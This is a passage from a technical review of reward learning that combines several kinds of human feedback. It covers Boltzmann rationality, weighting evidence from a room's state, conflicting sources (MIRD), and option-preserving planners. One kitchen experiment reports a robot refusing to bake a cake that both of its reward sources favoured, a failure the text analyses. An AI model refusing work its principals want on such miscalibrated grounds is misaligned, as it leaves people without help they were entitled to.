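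The approximation is close when one option is much better than the rest. Multiplying likelihoods means adding their logarithms, so a candidate reward's log-likelihood falls whenever Alice makes a choice that is worse for her under that reward, and β scales the drop. If she cares about the vase, preferring the fast clip loses her 2 units of reward. This lowers that candidate's log-likelihood by about 2 at β = 1 and about 4 at β = 2.

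So β has much the same effect as λ. Unlike λ, which has no meaning outside the sum, β describes how often people make mistakes, so researchers can check it against behaviour.

### Separating β from the size of the reward

β is hard to check because the likelihood contains β and the reward only as a product. Suppose Alice takes the faster of two otherwise equal routes 73% of the time. Then β times the value of the time saved is 1. The saving could be worth 1 to her with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. Watching her for longer would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

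*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data from a given source. If the robot knows β, Boltzmann-rational choices reveal the size of the reward, because the rate at which Alice picks the worse option shows how much worse it is for her. If she never made mistakes, her choices would show only which option she preferred, and doubling her reward would not change them. Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones in this theory. Skalse and colleagues caution that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. It also relies on β being right, since a robot that assumes half the real β will infer a reward twice as large.

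They also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. However, within a single environment, most of the sources they studied fail to distinguish similar sets of rewards, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

One of their general results is that anything that can be computed from a policy is at least as ambiguous as the policy itself. This applies to the state of a room, though it isn't among their sources, because the probabilities of the possible final states can be computed from Alice's policy and the dynamics. Even unlimited final states therefore couldn't separate two rewards that would look the same to a robot watching her all along. In practice the robot has only one state, which can't determine β either, because if Alice cares about the vase, the β that best explains finding it intact is infinite.

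One of three ways to put the sources on a common scale is calibration, in which researchers tell a person what reward to pursue and observe how often the person errs. This is practical for comparisons and short demonstrations, but not for evidence from the state of a home, because the person would have to live there for months pursuing a made-up reward.

Features that affect several sources also help. Suppose Alice takes the faster route on 73% of filmed walks and prefers the faster of two clips 88% of the time. Then β times the value of the time saved is 1 for walks and 2 for clips, so β for clips is twice β for walks, whatever the saving is worth. This ratio is enough to weigh the sources against each other, because multiplying every β by 10 and dividing the reward by 10 leaves all the likelihoods unchanged. The calculation assumes that she values saving time equally in both settings.

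The remaining option is normalisation, which fixes or limits the overall size of the weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), for example, requires the squares of the weights to sum to at most 1. This convention can change the result. In the vase room, the Alice who cares about the vase has weights of 1 on the time saved and −3 on a broken vase. Scaled so that their squares sum to 1, these become 0.32 and −0.95, while the indifferent Alice's weights of 1 and 0 stay the same. With β = 1 for the room and 2 for the comparison, the probability that Alice cares about the vase is then 0.78 instead of 0.42. To normalise in this way is in effect to assume that people who care about vases care less about time. A value of β from one study therefore can't simply be reused in another that scales its rewards differently.

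### Fitting β for each type of feedback

Most earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every type of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested whether this matters for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but did not test the state of the environment as a source. Simulated people moved around a grid of 100 squares in four colours, and the reward gave each colour a value. To fit β, the researchers collected five pieces of feedback under each of four known rewards. They then used the fitted value to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

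The fitted values of β were within about 0.06 of the true ones on average. When the simulated people were very noisy, a robot that used the fitted β did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. A robot that overestimates β treats slips as deliberate choices. If Alice cares about the vase but picks the fast clip by mistake, doubling β lowers the likelihood of her true reward from 0.119 to 0.018. The paper proves that this likelihood falls exponentially as β rises whenever the person has chosen a worse option.

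The matching argument that a low β is safe is weaker. According to the paper, if a person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. But the proof leaves out the normalising sum in the Boltzmann rule, and the claim fails in the vase room, where a larger penalty always explains an intact vase better than the true penalty does. The simulations support the advice to err on the low side, at least for a robot that only has to act on the inferred reward. Underestimating β barely hurt such a robot's performance, but the weights it inferred were further from the true ones. This would matter to a designer who wanted to add them to a specified reward, because their size would then affect the outcome.

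With several sources, setting the coefficient too low for only one also gives the others relatively more influence. In the vase example, halving both coefficients lowers the probability that Alice cares from 0.85 to 0.76, but halving only the coefficient for the room lowers it to 0.54.

Real people also have systematic biases, and the researchers tested whether a fitted β could compensate for them. One set of simulated people was short-sighted and judged experiences largely by their most intense moments. Regret, the share of achievable reward that the robot lost, was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome, because no value of β describes their behaviour well.

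In a user study, seven people steered through the grid with slippery controls at six steps per second, and also compared pairs of paths without time pressure. For each of five rewards, the researchers fitted β on the other four. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest improvement came when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The study had only 35 trials, and its interface was designed to make demonstrations hard, but it shows that using one β for both types of feedback can fit poorly.

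The calibration rewards are the main obstacle to using this method at home. The paper notes that a robot could instead fit β without knowing the reward, by averaging over the possible rewards, but doesn't test this.

### Mixing feedback types

A source's influence depends on its reliability, β, and on which reward functions it can rule out. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the second factor by assuming an expert teacher who never errs. It compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, but not the state of the environment.

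With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards, since each one shows that a path was at least as good as all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, because a teacher can compare any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places. Stops left the most in both cases, because a stop only compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself.

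*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback when people were reliable (high β), but comparisons were more informative when people were noisy (low β), even when β was the same for both types. A noisy person giving a demonstration can do anything and will often do something uninformative, whereas a comparison limits them to two options that the robot picked for their contrast. Because the ranking of feedback types depends on β, a fixed ranking cannot replace an estimate of β.

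Larian and colleagues also prove that feedback from one environment can leave ambiguity about the reward that no further feedback there will remove, when the layout never makes certain features vary independently. Their teaching method first picks environments that complement each other, then feedback within them. In ten repetitions on two kinds of grid, it lost little or no reward on held-out layouts, while feedback spread at random across environments lost more. The teacher has to know the true reward, so a robot couldn't run the method alone. But the limit on what one environment can teach applies directly to a robot that infers preferences from a single room, and giving that room more weight wouldn't overcome it.

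Bıyık and colleagues studied the order in which a robot should use its sources. Their method, DemPref, forms a prior from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons that the robot chooses. Demonstrations have their own coefficient, $\beta^D$, so a low value gives a broad prior that a few answers can override:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto p(\theta)\, \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \theta \cdot \sum_{i} \Phi(\tau_i)\Big)$$

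where $\Phi(\tau_i)$ is the total of each feature along demonstration $\tau_i$. The order makes no difference to the multiplication itself. It matters because a robot that already has a prior can choose better questions, while a demonstration contains the same information whenever it comes. Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof compares whole sequences of questions, although the robot picks them one at a time, and they acknowledge that this greedy approach has no general guarantee.

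*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) found that an earlier version of DemPref was significantly more efficient in simulations than a standard method that used only comparisons. The later version also learned more efficiently than the alternatives in tests that included two user studies with a robot arm, and participants preferred it. Neither version used the state of the environment, but the argument about order should still apply because the robot can observe the room before it asks Alice anything, and this takes none of her time.

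Lowering $\beta^D$ doesn't correct demonstrations that are consistently wrong in one direction. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and others suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drive. A demonstration from such a driver still shifts the reward towards bolder driving, however small its weight.

The same problem affects weights based on a model's own uncertainty. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trained separate reward models on simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar states, and comparisons between such descriptions. Again, the state of the environment was not a source. The researchers then combined the models, either with a plain average or by giving more weight to those with less uncertainty. The combination matched the best single type on the half-cheetah,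 but on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

The researchers suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. Even good estimates would measure only how much predictions differ between versions of a model trained on the same feedback. If the feedback has a consistent bias, every version can learn the same wrong reward and receive a large weight. The experiments also support treating the types of feedback differently, because the same amount of noise harmed models learned from ratings and comparisons more than those learned from descriptions.

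### When the room should count for less

None of these experiments shows how much weight to give the state of a room. Shah and colleagues used the state but tuned λ against a known true reward. Lindner and colleagues say only that the state can't completely replace other supervision. Still, the likelihood calculation shows which circumstances should weaken this evidence and by how much.

Jeon and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, take the length of Alice's history in the room as given. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she has crossed the room three times, once or not at all. The average probability of an intact vase is then 0.85 if she cares and 0.43 if she is indifferent, so finding the vase intact only doubles the odds that she cares, instead of multiplying them by 35. After the contrary comparison with β = 1, the probability that she cares is about one in four, so uncertainty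 about the history reverses the conclusion, just as a higher β for the comparison did.

Recent disruption has a similar effect. A removal firm may have put the vase there yesterday, in which case its condition has nothing to do with Alice. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of this, and the vase would certainly be intact in that case, the likelihood becomes

$$P(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\, P_{\text{Alice}}(\text{intact} \mid \theta)$$

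This can never multiply the odds by more than $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the vase's survival through three passages multiplies them by 6.1.

Evidence that may be irrelevant needs an $\varepsilon$, and lowering β is a poor substitute, though it seems simpler. With β for the room lowered to 0.5, three passages multiply the odds by 7.3, but ten multiply them by over 700, compared with only 3.5 under the allowance for disruption. A low β means that Alice is careless on each passage, and enough passages can make up for carelessness but not for the possibility that the vase wasn't there.

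The same limit applies to things that people can't affect. A robot that knows the dynamics needs no extra discount for them. RLSP, for example, gave no weight to the position of a train that moves by itself. A robot that is unsure of the dynamics should allow for its uncertainty. If it assigns a 50% probability to dust settling whatever anyone does, then seeing dust can at most double the odds that Alice likes dust.

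When several people share a home, the discount depends on whose preferences the robot wants to know. Suppose Alice and two flatmates have each crossed the room once. If their attitudes to the vase are unrelated, only Alice's crossing is evidence about her, and it multiplies the odds that she cares by 3.3. If they all have the same attitude, the three crossings multiply the odds that they care by 35. The state of a shared home is therefore weaker evidence about one person's tastes than about conditions that everyone respects.

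### Fixed, per-feature and learned weights

A room may be good evidence about vases and poor evidence about tidiness, and a single weight for the room can't express this, though it is easy to set and explain. Suppose the vase in Bob's room is intact, the floor is cluttered, and he asks the robot to tidy up. The room points to reward weights of −3 on broken vases and +2 on clutter. His request points to −1 on clutter, with a standard deviation of 1, and doesn't mention the vase. The prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. If we treat all three as Gaussian, the combined reward weight on each feature is an average in which each source counts in proportion to one over its variance.

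| Standard deviation of the room's evidence | Weight on broken vases | Weight on clutter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for both features | −2.4 | +0.44 |
| 4 for both features | −0.6 | −0.67 |
| 1 for vases, 4 for clutter | −2.4 | −0.67 |

Bob gets a tidy room with an intact vase only if the robot weights the room's evidence separately for each feature. If it trusts the room as evidence on both features, it prefers to keep the clutter. If it distrusts the room on both, it will tidy up but will also break the vase whenever that saves time worth 1.

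The version of RLSP that samples from the posterior could help with setting separate weights by providing a standard deviation for each feature. It wouldn't show that Bob is too busy to tidy, however, because that fact isn't in the model. A designer would have to decide that tidiness needs a discount, and then make the same judgment for every other feature. Separate weights also don't account for connections between features. In the battery grid, for example, batteries are connected to the running train, so discounting one weight without the other would change what the robot does.

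A robot could instead learn the weights along with the reward. Suppose it initially thinks β for the comparison is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Averaging over both values gives a 75% probability that Alice cares. Her answer was surprising given the state of her room, so the probability that β is 2 falls from 50% to 24%.

The robot could learn how reliable the room is in the same way, from Alice's later corrections. In an invented example, the robot uses the room to decide where ten objects belong and puts them there. Alice moves each object back with a probability of 10% if the room is a good guide and 50% if it is a poor one. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, the probability that the room is a good guide rises to 0.98 if she moves one object back and falls to 0.05 if she moves four. This method needs no calibration task and adapts to the particular household.

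It also has weaknesses that a fixed weight doesn't. Alice may leave an object in the wrong place because she is tired or hasn't noticed it, so her silence is only weak approval. Once the robot has rearranged things, the room also reflects the robot's choices, which it must not count as new evidence of Alice's preferences. The robot may learn little about vases from corrections about cushions, so it may still need separate weights. For damage that can't be undone, a correction comes too late, so the robot needs a cautious starting weight on those features.

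## When the sources contradict each other

Changing the weights changes how much each source influences the result, but it can't make contradictory sources agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants healthy avocado toast but has almost always chosen cake. A robot that learns from what people say may infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from what they do may infer just as confidently that she prefers cake. At least one of these inferences is based on a false assumption. Alice may have asked for toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but choose cake in moments of weakness.

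### Confident answers from contradictory evidence

Suppose Alice has asked for toast ten times and taken cake ten times. The robot considers three possibilities: she values toast 3 units above cake, she values cake 3 units above toast, or she values them equally. With β = 1 for both sources, someone who prefers toast by 3 units would ask for it 95.3% of the time and take cake 4.7% of the time. Either preference makes half of the observations very unlikely, so the probability of all twenty is about $3.5 \times 10^{-14}$. If she values them equally, each observation has a probability of 50%, and the probability of all twenty is about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. After normalising, the robot is more than 99.9999% sure that Alice values toast and cake equally, although neither her requests nor her choices suggest this.

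Leaving out the third possibility makes the answer fragile instead. Each request for toast multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 20, and each slice of cake divides them by 20. If she has taken cake twelve times and asked for toast ten times, the odds are about 400 to 1 that she prefers cake. Those odds come from just two extra slices, even though the probability of the evidence was only about 3 in 100 trillion if she does prefer cake. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so normalising hides how badly they all fit.

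Baur and colleagues tested their joint method, MAVRL, on simulated feedback that didn't fit its assumptions, for example because people made more mistakes than the model expected. When they corrupted only the comparisons, only the ratings or only the stops, the method kept at least 90% of its score on two grids, while models trained on the corrupted type alone kept between 22% and 79%. But corrupting the demonstrations cut the joint method to 38% of its score on one grid and 50% on the other, about as bad as corrupting everything. This may be because the likelihood of a demonstration includes a factor for every step, so even one bad demonstration can have a large effect. Most of these corruptions added noise, which other feedback can help cancel out. Alice's words and choices are harder to reconcile because each is consistent and they point in opposite directions.

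### What a combined belief should achieve

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to hold a broader distribution over rewards, rather than trying to decide which reward is right. They base the design of that distribution on how the robot will use it. The robot has to act before it knows everything. For example, a household robot should be able to bake a cake without first learning how its owner likes the walls painted. It also has to be able to learn more later, and to preserve option value in the meantime by keeping several outcomes reachable. These requirements lead to four desiderata.

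The distribution should allow for errors in individual weights. If each weight in each reward has a small, independent chance of being wrong, then wherever the two rewards disagree, one of them probably has the right weight, but which one may vary by feature. The distribution should therefore include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. In the vase room, the request gives weights of 1 on the door and 0 on broken vases, and the room might give 0 and −3. One of the four combinations is 1 and −3, and a robot with that reward takes the detour to the door.

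When two sources of evidence imply different rewards, the assistant should also consider rewards that make intermediate trade-offs. In one example, an assistant can book Alice a 9-hour flight for \$1, a 5-hour flight for \$2, a 2-hour flight for \$6 or a 1-hour flight for \$9. She has asked for the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, but her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The \$9 flight is best under the first reward, and the \$1 flight is best under the second. The \$2 flight is best if both weights are −5, and the \$6 flight is best if the weights are −4 per dollar and −6 per hour. An assistant that considers all four rewards plausible has a reason to check with Alice before booking.

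The distribution should be informative where the sources agree. If both rewards lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask about soap. Krasheninnikov and colleagues define three versions of this requirement. The strong version applies to each feature separately. If the two rewards lead to behaviours with the same expected total of a feature, every reward in the distribution must lead to that total. The medium version applies only when the two rewards lead to the same expected totals for all features, and the weak version only when every feature-by-feature combination of the two rewards also leads to those totals.

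Finally, the distribution should be balanced, so that rewards drawn from it lead to each of the two original behaviours about equally often. Otherwise, a robot that protects options in proportion to their probability will neglect the less likely behaviour.

Robustness trades off against informativeness. If the robot trusts whatever the sources agree on, it can act, but it has no protection when both are wrong about the same thing. If it doubts even what they agree on, it will rarely find anything it can safely do.

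### Harsanyi's case for adding

Adding the rewards can lose something that both behaviours had in common. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this with two rewards over three features, [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0]. For example, the features could be clean dishes, a clean floor and an intact vase, with invented values for three plans.

| Plan | Clean dishes | Clean floor | Intact vase | Dishes reward | Floor reward | Sum |
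|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A robot that follows the dishes reward chooses plan A, and one that follows the floor reward chooses plan B. Both plans leave the vase intact. A robot that follows the sum of the two rewards chooses plan C and breaks the vase, because neither reward gives it any weight.

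If the two rewards contain everything Alice cares about, plan C is the best choice, and Harsanyi's theorem explains why. Pivato lists the theorem's conditions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Each person must rank lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and so must society. If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is (Pareto indifference), its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant, though the weights can be negative. The weights are all positive if society also prefers any lottery that at least one person prefers and everyone else finds at least as good. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, so it can't supply a value for λ.

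If the two rewards belonged to two people, a coin toss between plans A and B would give each person an expected reward of 0.5, while plan C would give each 0.9. The stronger Pareto condition would therefore require the robot to prefer C to the coin toss. This is reasonable for two people, because each has a claim to what they want. But the two rewards are estimates of what one person wants, and the robot has no obligation to satisfy a mistaken estimate.

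The Pareto condition is therefore the one that fails here. In the room where the vase stood far from Alice's route, RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero when her starting point was known, and her request gave them a weight of exactly zero. Pareto indifference would require the robot to be indifferent to breaking the vase, although both weights may be this small only because evidence is missing.

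Economists have questioned the Pareto condition even for people. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to fight, but only because their beliefs contradict each other. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. The paper calls this "spurious unanimity" and applies the Pareto condition only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Alice's case is similar. One reward assumes that she says what she wants and the other that she does what she wants, so agreement between them may also be accidental.

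### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose an algorithm called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which combines the behaviour that the rewards produce instead of their weights. It borrows from inverse reward design the assumption that a reward is evidence mainly through the behaviour it produces in its original environment. To draw one reward from the combined distribution, MIRD takes three steps:

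1. It draws a mixing proportion, $b$, between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories. For each one, it picks the first reward with probability $b$ and the second otherwise, and a simulated Boltzmann-rational agent pursues the chosen reward.
3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward that best explains the whole set, as though one agent had produced it.

Repeating these steps with new values of $b$ gives many rewards, which together represent the robot's belief. The distribution of $b$ can favour one source, but it was symmetric in the tests.

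The first theorem describes how a robot behaves if it follows any of these rewards with the same level of noise as the simulated agents. Its feature expectations are always a mixture of those of the two original behaviours:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = b\,\mathcal{F}^{\theta_1} + (1-b)\,\mathcal{F}^{\theta_2}$$

The proof relies on the fact that maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the version MIRD uses, finds a reward whose feature expectations match the average feature totals of the trajectories it receives. In MIRD, a share $b$ of those trajectories comes from the first reward and the rest from the second, so their average is the mixture. This is exact only if the simulated set is large enough to average out random variation. Strong informativeness follows, because if both behaviours have the same total of some feature, any mixture of them does too.

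The second theorem guarantees that following any reward in MIRD's distribution earns at least as much true reward as the worse of the two original behaviours, no matter how the true reward weighs the features. This holds because the true reward is a weighted sum of features, so a mixture of behaviours earns a mixture of their rewards. If one behaviour earns 8 and the other earns 2, every mixture earns between 2 and 8. The guarantee covers only the environment used for the simulation, and it helps little if both sources are bad.

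The sum of the rewards has no such guarantee. Suppose Alice cares only about the vase in the table above. Plans A and B each earn 1, but a robot that follows the sum chooses plan C and earns 0. If the simulated agents nearly always pick their best plan, MIRD is fitted only to trajectories that leave the vase intact. To explain why none follows plan C, it has to give intact vases a positive weight, which neither original reward did.

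However, MIRD does badly in the original vase room, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test. Given only the request, the robot breaks the vase on its way to the door, and given only the state-inferred reward, it usually stays still. By the first theorem, a reward that gets the robot to the door nine times out of ten must also have it break 0.9 vases per trip on average, because no mixture of these two behaviours reliably reaches the door with the vase intact. The weighted sum can produce the detour around the vase because it treats the two rewards as covering different things, whereas MIRD treats them as rival accounts of everything Alice wants.

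A variant called MIRD-IF, for independent features, can produce the detour. In the second step, it draws from all the feature-by-feature combinations of the two original rewards instead of only the two rewards themselves, with a separate mixing proportion for each combination. In the vase room, one of these combinations rewards the door and penalises broken vases. However, the robot also has to consider combinations nobody intended, such as one that rewards nothing. The number of combinations doubles with every feature on which the sources differ, so ten such features give 1,024.

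Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both versions with simpler methods. The Gaussian method treats each reward as the true reward plus random noise. Two other methods take averages with randomly drawn weights. One averages the two original rewards, and the other averages all the feature-by-feature combinations. The uniform points method picks one of the combinations at random.

| Method | Strongest informativeness satisfied | Includes feature-by-feature combinations | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
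|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | none | yes | yes | no |
| Averages of the two rewards | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Averages of all combinations | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Uniform points | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

Only MIRD satisfies strong informativeness, because it leaves out the feature-by-feature combinations that would protect it if both sources were partly wrong.

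### Blocking actions that close off options

To act on a distribution over rewards, a robot needs a suitable planner. Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapted attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The method penalises a robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of other rewards, which needn't have anything to do with what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated rewards made robots cautious but still effective.

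The adapted planner uses rewards drawn from the combined distribution and measures how much an action reduces the value the robot could still achieve under them, compared with doing nothing for one step (∅):

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\ 0)\big]$$

It then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \mu\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$$

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The original method puts the penalty into the reward, so it counts against every plan that will eventually have a large impact. The adapted version applies it only when choosing the next action. A robot can therefore start on something that may lead to an irreversible step and stop just before taking it.

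Suppose the robot has one piece of dough and thinks it equally likely that Alice wants only cake or only toast. The right food is worth 1, and a delay of one step reduces that by 2%. Baking a cake now has an expected value of 0.5, and waiting a step before baking has an expected value of 0.49. But baking uses up the dough, which loses 0.98 if Alice wants toast, so its impact is 0.49. With μ = 1, baking scores 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49, so the robot waits. Making the dough had no such impact, because both foods need it.

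By the same calculation, the robot would bake only if it were more than 98% sure that Alice wanted cake. Without new information it would wait forever, so the planner makes sense only for a robot that can keep learning, for instance by asking Alice. The choice of μ also matters. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a way to adjust such a penalty while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The same paper notes that the original method also penalises increases in what a robot can achieve, which helps avoid incentives to manipulate particular capabilities. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave up this protection by counting only decreases.

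### The kitchen experiments

They tested all seven methods with this planner in a small gridworld kitchen called Cooking. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. Each test used five random seeds.

In one test, one reward gave 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gave 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. Both weights of 3 might be mistaken, in which case Alice wants only pasta, so a robot that allows for this should save the flour. The four methods that include feature-by-feature combinations saved it. MIRD and averages of the two original rewards led the robot to make dough, since neither source would lead it to make pasta. The sum is a single reward, so the planner had no other options to protect, and the robot went on to make cake or toast.

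Krasheninnikov and colleagues also scored the same test for strong informativeness, and the results reversed. Both sources lead to food made from dough, so making dough now counted as correct and saving the flour counted as too cautious. Which robot did better depends on whether both sources could be wrong about the same thing, and we can't tell that from the distribution alone.

Only one test used a state-inferred reward. In it, the kitchen already contained a cake, and RLSP gave cakes a weight of about 0.1, compared with 1 in the hand-written reward. Six of the seven methods baked another cake, which both rewards favoured. The Gaussian method did not bake one. Its distribution over the cake weight had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the planner protected the value of a kitchen without another cake.

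So the robot refused to do something that both of its sources favoured, because the rewards were small relative to the standard deviation. The standard deviation depends only on how noisy the designer assumes the sources to be. Multiplying both rewards by 10 would therefore raise the mean to 5.5 without changing the standard deviation or the behaviour the rewards favour, and the robot would be almost certain that Alice likes cake. MIRD avoids this failure because it uses the behaviour that each reward produces, and both rewards lead to cake.

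In the last test, one reward gave 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The robot was supposed to make dough and stop. When the two rewards were added together, it always made toast. Across a range of penalty strengths, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the larger reward determine what the robot did, but they sometimes led it to do nothing. If all the simulated trajectories in a set make toast, inverse reinforcement learning may explain them with a negative weight on dough, and the planner then avoids making any. MIRD-IF was also less balanced than MIRD, although the table lists it as meeting the balance requirement. Of its four combinations of toast and cake weights, two favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither.

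Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for a robot that has to act on the distribution over rewards, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution includes the true reward. If the only aim is to preserve option value, uniform points also works well and is much simpler. MIRD has to run inverse reinforcement learning once for every reward it draws, which they say could take too much computation in realistic environments. They also assumed that the dynamics were known, that all states could be listed, and that rewards were weighted sums of features. They didn't test how well the distributions work for choosing which questions to ask. All the tests with conflicting rewards used two hand-written rewards, so they don't show how MIRD handles a conflict between a reward inferred from the state of a room and a person's request.

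### Detecting that a model is wrong

MIRD allows for error without checking whether there is any. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot check by inferring β together with the reward. If someone's behaviour looks close to random under every reward the robot can consider, the fitted β will be low for all of them. The person may be clumsy, but the rewards the robot can consider may also leave out something the person cares about. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input. The researchers fixed the overall size of the reward weights so that values of β could be compared.

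In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the correct reward had a high β in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model didn't include as a feature, β was low for every reward.

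But when the person started in a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The robot also made the opposite error when people wanted the cup near the table. They lowered it gradually, while the best path under the robot's reward went straight down, so their demonstrations looked poor and the robot needed several of them to identify the right reward.

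For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues derived a quick estimate from how hard the person pushes:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2c\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

Here $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $c$ is the penalty on effort. A sideways push that brings the cup slightly nearer the table is an inefficient way to do that, so the person probably had some other purpose. In tests with another 12 people, the estimate was significantly higher when the robot's known features included the one they were correcting.

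Later work uses a low β to decide how the robot responds. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot learns a new feature from the person when β is low. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the robot barely changes its reward after a correction that it can't explain. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) drops the fixed list of features. This removes one source of misspecification but could make others harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive set of rewards can explain more of the inputs that the robot should flag.

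This kind of detection is difficult with the state of a room, because some reward nearly always explains that state well. Bob's mess is consistent with his not minding mess, so β stays high and the robot gets no sign that he is merely busy. The error may show up only when he asks the robot to tidy up.

In the toast example, a single β for both sources would reveal the conflict. Whichever preference the robot assumes, half the evidence contradicts it, so the best-fitting β is zero. Separate values of β would instead leave the robot uncertain about what Alice prefers. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to her words being uninformative (β = 0) and, independently, a 50% chance to her choices being uninformative. After ten requests for toast and ten slices of cake, it gives each preference a probability of about 49.8% and indifference only 0.3%. With twelve slices, the odds that she prefers cake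 are 3.6 to 1 instead of 400 to 1. So ordinary multiplication can produce the broader distribution that Krasheninnikov and colleagues want if the model allows for a source to be useless, though it can't show which source is useless.

More behaviour of the same kind won't settle this either. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone can't reveal both a person's preferences and how rational they are. Someone has to make a normative assumption about, for example, whether Alice's cravings count as what she wants. Economists who combine what people say with what they choose also rely on assumptions. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) points out that much of this work restricts how far the preferences behind the two can differ. A robot that did the same would assume away most of the conflict between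 toast and cake.

Theorists have also asked which errors a model can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a model robust to an error if learning from data that contains the error still yields a reward equivalent to the true one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises related results by Skalse and Abate, who found that models that assume perfect choices tolerate no misspecification, while Boltzmann-rational models tolerate quite a range. But these results are for inverse reinforcement learning from a single source of behaviour. An error that is harmless there, such as a β that is too low, can matter when the inferred reward is added to another.

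Most recent methods address ambiguous evidence, not contradictory evidence. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) prepares the learner for the worst reward that is still compatible with the feedback, but if the feedback contradicts itself, there may be no compatible reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) interprets a demonstration and an instruction together, so that "Stay away" can refer to the laptop the person avoided in the demonstration.

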